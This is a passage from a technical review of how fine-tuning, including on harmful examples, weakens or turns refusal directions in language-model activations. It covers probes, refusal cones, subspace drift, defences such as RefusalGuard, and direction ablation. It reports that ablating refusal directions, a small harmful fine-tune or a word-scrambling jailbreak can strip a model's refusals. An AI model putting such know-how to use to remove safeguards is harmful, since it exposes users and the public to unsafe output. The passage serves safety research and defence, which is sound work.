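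They also found that a fixed refusal-style prefix could cut the rate of unsafe answers by 50% without training. That fits their account, but a model that has just written the start of a refusal is likely to continue it even if their account is wrong. Cao and colleagues provide better evidence of where the change becomes visible. At the template's last token, the fine-tunes that kept refusal began to differ from those that lost it between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, and the difference was largest in the last third.

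### The choice of layer can decide the score

An activation at a given layer depends only on the layers up to that one, so the Qwen3.5-27B fine-tune that changed only layers 48 to 63 has a cosine of exactly 1 at layer 28. Han and Takahashi's two other measurements at that layer, a 0.0% difference in weights and a separation ratio of 1.00, were just as uninformative.

That model's safety score was almost the same as its aligned model's, so an experiment by Lee and colleagues better shows how badly a measurement at an early layer can mislead. They froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the training on 100 harmful examples, so that only layers 18 to 31 could change. Refusal fell to between 0% and 1%, and a separate safety classifier rated 89% to 92% of the answers unsafe. On any prompt, the activations up to layer 17 are identical to the aligned model's, so a refusal direction from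 layer 15 would still have a cosine of 1 with the old one.

Repeating the patching on this model restored refusal only at layer 27 or 28. The damage had moved, so researchers can't expect to find it at the same layer every time.

Measuring halfway through the network, as Han and Takahashi did in every model family, can also miss a change in an ordinary fine-tune. Cao and colleagues found that the difference between fine-tunes that kept refusal and those that lost it was visible by the halfway point in five of their eight models. It appeared later in the other three, and latest in Qwen3-32B. This may be one reason the cosines in the public checkpoints were so loosely related to safety.

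The choice of tokens causes a similar problem. Some of Han and Takahashi's cosines shifted by about 0.5 when they changed the layer or the number of final tokens they averaged over. They don't explain these shifts, but averaging over tokens can easily produce one. Suppose the harmfulness contrast h and the refusal contrast r are perpendicular unit vectors, and fine-tuning leaves h unchanged but turns r into a vector r′ perpendicular to both. The averages of the two contrasts before and after fine-tuning are (h + r)/2 and (h + r′)/2.

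| Tokens read | Cosine before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Request's last token | 1 |
| Template's last token | 0 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 |

All three describe the same fine-tune. The average combines one direction that stayed the same with another that turned completely, so it doesn't correspond to a moderate change in either.

The refusal direction doesn't always come from the template's last token. In the two Llama-3 models, Arditi and colleagues took it from the marker that closes the user's turn, right after the request. Cao and colleagues didn't read the tokens between the request's last token and the template's last token, so it is unclear whether a direction from this marker would behave more like the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction after fine-tuning. Two studies of Llama-3 could therefore report different cosines for "the refusal direction" only because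 they took it from different tokens.

Refusal may also depend on several tokens. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) used activation patching to find which positions affect whether a model refuses. In late layers, the second-to-last position still had a clear effect and the third-to-last had a small one. In a comparison task that required identifying a name, almost all of the effect was at the last position. A contrast vector from the template's last token may therefore leave out part of what makes a model refuse.

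The template's last token has a different meaning in models that reason before answering, because they begin their reasoning there instead of their answer. Cao and colleagues tested one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Retention at the template's last token was 0.60 to 0.70 after training on the instruction datasets. At the request's last token, it was 1.01 to 1.04, whichever dataset the model was trained on. They left this model out of their main results because these fine-tunes nearly stopped it from reasoning, so its answers before and after were not comparable.

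### A readable signal need not be one the model uses

A probe shows that a researcher can extract information from the activations, but not that the model uses that information to generate its output. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and make no causal claim about either token.

The objection is serious because probes can detect harmfulness even in models that never learned to refuse. Lee and colleagues tested three base models and found that probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models trained from them. A classifier that only counted the words in each prompt reached 0.834 to 0.846. Much of what survives fine-tuning at the request's last token may therefore be general knowledge about the request's topic, which comes from pretraining and which fine-tuning puts little pressure on the model to lose.

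A signal can also be readable at some layers and affect the model's behavior at others. *function vectors as a model diffing tool*, a post on LessWrong, reports that probes could read personality traits about six layers away from where the model depended on them. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10 in a single pass affected refusal tokens, but the effect disappeared before the output.

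Changing a probe's score does not necessarily change behaviour either. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports that when models without a working refusal mechanism were trained to satisfy a frozen harmfulness probe, their activations shifted across the probe's fixed boundary, but harmfulness remained readable and their output stayed largely harmful. Chua and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks from a method that rewrites the request drew harmful answers even though they activated the refusal direction.

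Despite this objection, the 138 fine-tunes still show that refusal can weaken without the model losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, because the old readout still separates the two. The objection does rule out the stronger claim that the model still "knows" a request is harmful in a sense that guides its behaviour. For aligned models, the best evidence for that claim is an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about whether a request could cause harm. Nobody has reported that experiment on fine-tunes like those of Cao and colleagues.

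The link between the template's last token and refusal is closer but still a correlation. It holds across fine-tunes and across individual requests, and the readout changes before most of the change in behaviour. The drift would produce this order if it caused the loss of refusal, since a request has to drift some distance before the model answers it. The same order would appear if another change in the same activations caused the loss and took longer to have its full effect.

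A direct test would restore the lost signal, and Lee and colleagues came close to this in their harmful fine-tunes. Writing the aligned model's refusal direction back into the damaged layers of Llama-3.1-8B restored little refusal, although replacing the whole activation had restored it. Reducing the full replacement to a single direction also recovered little in Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, but in OLMo-2-13B it could work as well as the full replacement. In at least some models, then, harmful fine-tuning damages more than one direction, and the cosine similarity between refusal directions doesn't measure the damage to the others.

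## When the direction turns and refusal survives

Cosine similarity alone doesn't show whether a model has kept or lost refusal. Estimation noise can lower the score when nothing has changed, and a model can still refuse after its refusal direction has really turned. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, found that safety training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's while making successful attacks rarer.

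Refusal may survive because later layers change along with the direction. Suppose a later layer detects harmful requests by taking the dot product of the activation with a weight vector w. If the contrast vector is (10, 0) and w is (1, 0), the signal is 10. Fine-tuning usually updates many layers at once, so it could move the contrast vector to (0, 10) and w to (0, 1). The signal would still be 10, although the cosine between the old and new contrast vectors would be 0.

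The contrast can also pick up a component unrelated to refusal. Fine-tuning on code, for instance, might make a model represent the technical content of harmful requests more strongly. If the contrast becomes (10, 10) and w stays at (1, 0), the signal is again 10, but the cosine falls to 0.71.

A third possibility is that several directions can trigger refusal. The contrast vector would then reflect the mixture of these directions that harmful requests activate, and fine-tuning could change that mixture without removing any of the directions.

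### Two directions that each trigger refusal

Suppose a model refuses a request if either of two numbers in its activation is at least 5. Harmless requests are at (0, 0) and harmful ones are at the position in the table. All four checkpoints refuse every harmful request, and ablating a checkpoint's own direction stops it from refusing. The last two columns show the effect of using the aligned model's direction instead.

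| Checkpoint | Harmful requests | Cosine with the old direction | Harmful requests, old direction ablated | Harmless requests, old contrast added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | (10, 0) | 1 | Answers | Refuses |
| New mixture | (6, 8) | 0.6 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Complete turn | (0, 10) | 0 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Complete turn, and only the second number triggers refusal | (0, 10) | 0 | Refuses | Answers |

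The two checkpoints whose refusal direction turned completely have the same cosine and the same refusal rate. Ablating the old direction doesn't distinguish them. Adding it still affects one checkpoint, even though harmful requests no longer activate that direction, but has no effect on the other.

### Refusal cones

Real chat models also have more than one direction that affects refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions by optimising a vector's effect on refusal instead of averaging activations. They looked for whole regions in which every direction works, which they call *concept cones*. A cone with N dimensions consists of all the non-zero vectors

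λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length one. With two dimensions, this is the quarter of a plane between b₁ and b₂.

They found cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating each one. The weakest sampled directions worked less well as the number of dimensions grew, so five is not a sharp limit. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

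Since b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular, two effective refusal directions in one unchanged model can have a cosine of 0. Two directions in the same cone can't have a negative cosine, because their cosine is a sum of products of non-negative numbers. If a re-estimated direction has a negative cosine with the old one, at least one of them lies outside that cone.

The cones show which directions affect refusal when a researcher intervenes on them. An ordinary refusal direction is a difference of means, which depends on which directions the prompts activate, so the cones don't show how far it will turn.

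### Perpendicular directions can still affect each other

Two refusal directions can be perpendicular without being separate mechanisms. Ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute new values from the altered activations. Suppose a harmful request is at (10, 4), and the next layer adds half of the first number to the second, giving (10, 9). Ablating the first direction before that layer leaves (0, 4), so the layer adds 0 and the second number stays at 4 instead of rising to 9. Under the rule in the earlier example, neither number then triggers refusal.

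Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence in Gemma 2 2B between the difference-of-means direction and an optimised refusal direction perpendicular to it. Ablating either one made the other weaker in the activations at later layers. An old direction can therefore still contribute to refusal in a fine-tuned model even if its cosine similarity with the new one is 0.

They proposed a stricter criterion, *representational independence*. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer tested. Several refusal directions came close to meeting it, and ablating each one affected refusal more than ablating random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew as they ablated more of these directions together, and with four or more it exceeded the effect of ablating the difference-of-means direction. Ablating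 several difference-of-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

This is good evidence that the directions capture different parts of refusal, but they may not be fully distinct mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues point out that they optimised all the directions towards the same target answers.

### Comparing subspaces with principal angles

If refusal involves several directions, it makes sense to compare the *subspace* they span, which contains every linear combination of them. *Principal angles* extend the angle between two directions to subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on until there are as many angles as dimensions.

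If the columns of a matrix B₀ are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the old subspace, and the columns of B₁ do the same for the new subspace, then the singular values σ₁, …, σₖ of B₀ᵀB₁ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. When k = 1, the only singular value is |r̂ · r̂′|, the absolute value of the ordinary cosine.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, summarise the angles in one number:

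drift = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σₖ) / k

Drift is 0 if the subspaces are the same and 1 if they are perpendicular. In the earlier example, the aligned model and the checkpoint whose direction turned completely can both refuse along either axis. Their refusal directions have a cosine of 0, but their refusal subspaces are the same plane, so both principal cosines are 1 and the drift is 0. If fine-tuning had replaced the second axis with a third axis, the principal cosines would be 1 and 0, and the drift would be 0.5.

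Low drift doesn't guarantee that the cone is unchanged, because a subspace also contains the reverse of every direction in it. The quarter-plane between b₁ and b₂ spans the same plane as the one between b₁ and −b₂, but adding −b₂ might make a model less likely to refuse. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri acknowledge that drift doesn't fully describe a change in a cone, so they also track how evenly activations are spread across its directions. Some drift could also come from the optimiser, which might find a different set of directions each time it runs. Extracting the subspace twice from the aligned model would show how much drift to expect without fine-tuning.

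*RefusalGuard* separates rotation of the subspace from loss of activity within the old one. It measures that activity using the frozen B₀. For an activation x on a harmful prompt, the *projected magnitude* ‖B₀ᵀx‖ is the length of the part of x inside the old subspace. Either the magnitude or the subspace can change while the other stays the same. This extends the earlier distinction between frozen and re-estimated directions to several dimensions. The magnitude discards sign and includes anything harmful and harmless prompts have in common, so the same measurement on harmless prompts is a useful comparison.

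Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tracked projected magnitude and drift while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples. The magnitude fell while drift and attack success rose, so the experiment can't show whether rotation alone would have weakened refusal.

Their defence penalises changes to activations inside the old subspace but not changes perpendicular to it, so it protects the projection more directly than the angle. After training on the ten examples, attacks succeeded 68% to 75% of the time with ordinary LoRA and 1% to 3% with the defence, across two models and three sets of harmful prompts. The defence keeps the model's weights frozen and learns small edits to its activations, so the comparison with LoRA doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. A better baseline is the same editing method without the penalty. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri plot that baseline for Llama, which also lost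 refusal.

### A readout that survives the turn

Tsatsos provides the clearest evidence that a direction can turn substantially while the base model's probe keeps working. The size of the turn between a base model and its successor didn't predict how well the probe worked on the successor. The probe's AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 for the five turns of more than 30°, and rose by 0.006 and 0.027 for the two smallest turns, of about 17°. Results were similar on prompts from OR-Bench, which the training had not used, where the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

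Probes with quite different weights can perform almost equally well. Tsatsos trained a new probe on each reasoning model and compared its weights with the old probe's. The cosines were only 0.67 to 0.77, but the old probe's AUC was just 0.006 to 0.033 lower. Some of the difference in weights may come from the training procedure, since two probes can differ even when the underlying directions agree.

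The shape of the activations can help to explain why the old probe lost so little. If the two classes were round clouds of equal size, a frozen probe would keep a share cos θ of the best available separation, or 87% after a 30° turn. In real models, the spread of activations within each class differs by direction. Let s be the spread along the old direction and t the spread along the perpendicular direction into which the contrast has turned. If the two vary independently,

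share kept = 1 / √(1 + tan²θ × s²/t²)

If t is twice s, the frozen probe keeps 96% after a 30° turn, because the contrast's new component is so noisy that it adds little useful information. If t is half of s, the share falls to 65%, because the new component is very informative and the frozen probe can't use it. The frozen probe kept more than cos θ in the reasoning models, but in the instruction-tuned models its share ranged from 7 percentage points below cos θ to 8 above, so this advantage isn't general.

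A 30° turn is also ordinary for these models, so it isn't evidence of damage specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". In the reasoning models, these directions turned by about as much as the safety direction, and the direction for prompt length turned further in every model family.

Tsatsos rescaled the activations by the base model's standard deviations before computing all these angles. Without that step, the cosine for one pair of models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its reasoning successor, ranged from 0.63 (a turn of 51°) to 0.99 (8°) across overlapping sets of prompts. Tsatsos attributes this instability to a few very large coordinates.

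### Directions that survive later training

A surviving readout doesn't prove that the model still uses the old direction. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, provide causal evidence from models trained to have several ways of refusing. Their method alternates between finding a refusal direction and training the model to refuse without any of the directions found so far. After ten rounds, they tested the directions from every round on the final model.

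Many of the directions still worked. In Llama-3 8B, five of the ten reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 80% when added individually, and three reduced it to below 10%. Six directions reduced compliance to below 80% in Gemma-2 2B, and four did in Gemma-2 9B. Some directions can therefore keep their effect through later weight updates, even when the model is trained to refuse without them.

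The final Llama model didn't depend on these directions, though. Ablating all ten raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. In a variant that removed only the newest direction at each stage of training, the share rose to 97%. Five directions in the variant had also reduced compliance to below 80%, so a direction that can cause refusal can't necessarily serve as a backup when others are gone.

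Ordinary chat models seem to lack such backups. When Coalson and Hong ablated the difference-of-means direction in four of them, the share of harmful answers rose from 1–3% to 60–92%. The either-or rule in the two-number example therefore fits their specially trained models better than ordinary ones. If an ordinary fine-tuned model still refuses after its direction has turned, a change in later layers or unrelated content in the contrast may be a more likely explanation than an intact backup.

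The last five directions in Llama had a cosine of about 0 with the model's activations on every kind of prompt tested. Some directions may therefore affect refusal when a researcher adds them but have little effect on it otherwise.

### Testing each direction in the other model

The best way to find out whether refusal still depends on an old direction is to repeat the addition and ablation experiments across checkpoints. The researcher tests the aligned model's direction in the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuned model's direction in the aligned one. Each model's own direction provides a benchmark for the size of the effect. For the old direction in the fine-tuned model, the results suggest different explanations:

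| Adding the old direction | Ablating the old direction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Causes refusal | Reduces refusal | The model still relies on it |
| Causes refusal | Has little effect | The model responds to it but doesn't need it |
| Has little effect | Reduces refusal | It contributes to refusal but isn't enough alone |
| Has little effect | Has little effect | Refusal depends on something else |

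The reverse test is harder to interpret because the new direction usually contains part of the old one. At a cosine of 0.7, adding a vector of length 10 along the new direction to the aligned model's activations also moves them by 7 along the old direction, which may be enough to cause refusal. Adding only u, the part of the new direction perpendicular to the old one, is more informative. If u causes refusal in both models, the aligned model already responded to it, and fine-tuning probably changed the mixture. If u causes refusal only in the fine-tuned model, later layers have probably adapted. If u causes refusal in neither model, it may represent content unrelated to refusal.

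Random directions are a necessary control, since any large disturbance can change a model's answers. Coalson and Hong studied a jailbreak that scrambles word order. In one version of Gemma-2 9B, it suppressed the refusal direction by 96% and succeeded 82% of the time. Restoring the direction cut its success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%.

A random direction is a weak control for ablation. In 4,096 dimensions, it accounts for only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length on average, so removing it changes almost nothing. A direction from an unrelated contrast, such as long versus short prompts, is a fairer control.

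### What transfers from base models to chat models

Du, Li and colleagues ran half of this test by applying base models' refusal directions to the chat models trained from them. They describe the transfer as limited. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B, described earlier, fit that conclusion, but those for the other models are more varied. The table shows the share of prompts refused.

| Model and direction used | Harmful prompts, after ablation | Harmless prompts, after addition |
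|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-9B chat**, no intervention | 98% | 2% |
| Its own direction | 0% | 75% |
| The base model's direction | 87% | 9% |
| **Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat**, no intervention | 85% | 3% |
| Its own direction | 4% | 68% |
| The base model's direction | 13% | 27% |
| **Tulu 3 SFT**, no intervention | 99% | 1% |
| Its own direction | 79% | 100% |
| The base model's direction | 99% | 85% |

Gemma fits Du, Li and colleagues' conclusion, since adding or ablating the base model's direction had little effect. Qwen doesn't, because ablating the base model's direction removed most of its refusals, almost as many as ablating Qwen's own direction. In Tulu 3 SFT, adding the base model's direction caused refusal, but ablating it changed nothing. That could mean that the direction can still trigger refusal in Tulu, even though its refusals don't depend on it. Du, Li and colleagues suggest instead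 that this model may simply be easier to push into refusing. Testing random vectors would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include them.

Two details make the Llama results harder to interpret. The selected directions came from the same layer but from different tokens: the fourth from the end in the base model, the second from the end in Tulu and the last in the official chat model. This difference in tokens may explain part of the low cosine similarity between the base and chat directions. In Gemma and Qwen, both directions came from the same layer and token. The researchers also added each contrast vector at its original length, so a base model's direction could have a weak effect because its contrast vector was short. Ablation doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on the vector's length.

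The direction transferred much better between the two Llama models that had already learned to refuse. Ablating Tulu's direction in the official chat model reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 36%, and adding it made the model refuse 98% of harmless ones. The two models were trained separately from the same base. A fine-tuned model usually stays closer to the aligned model it started from than a chat model does to its base, so the old direction might transfer even better after fine-tuning. The tool-calling version of Qwen3-1.7B would be a good model to test, because its direction had turned by 45° although its safety score had risen.
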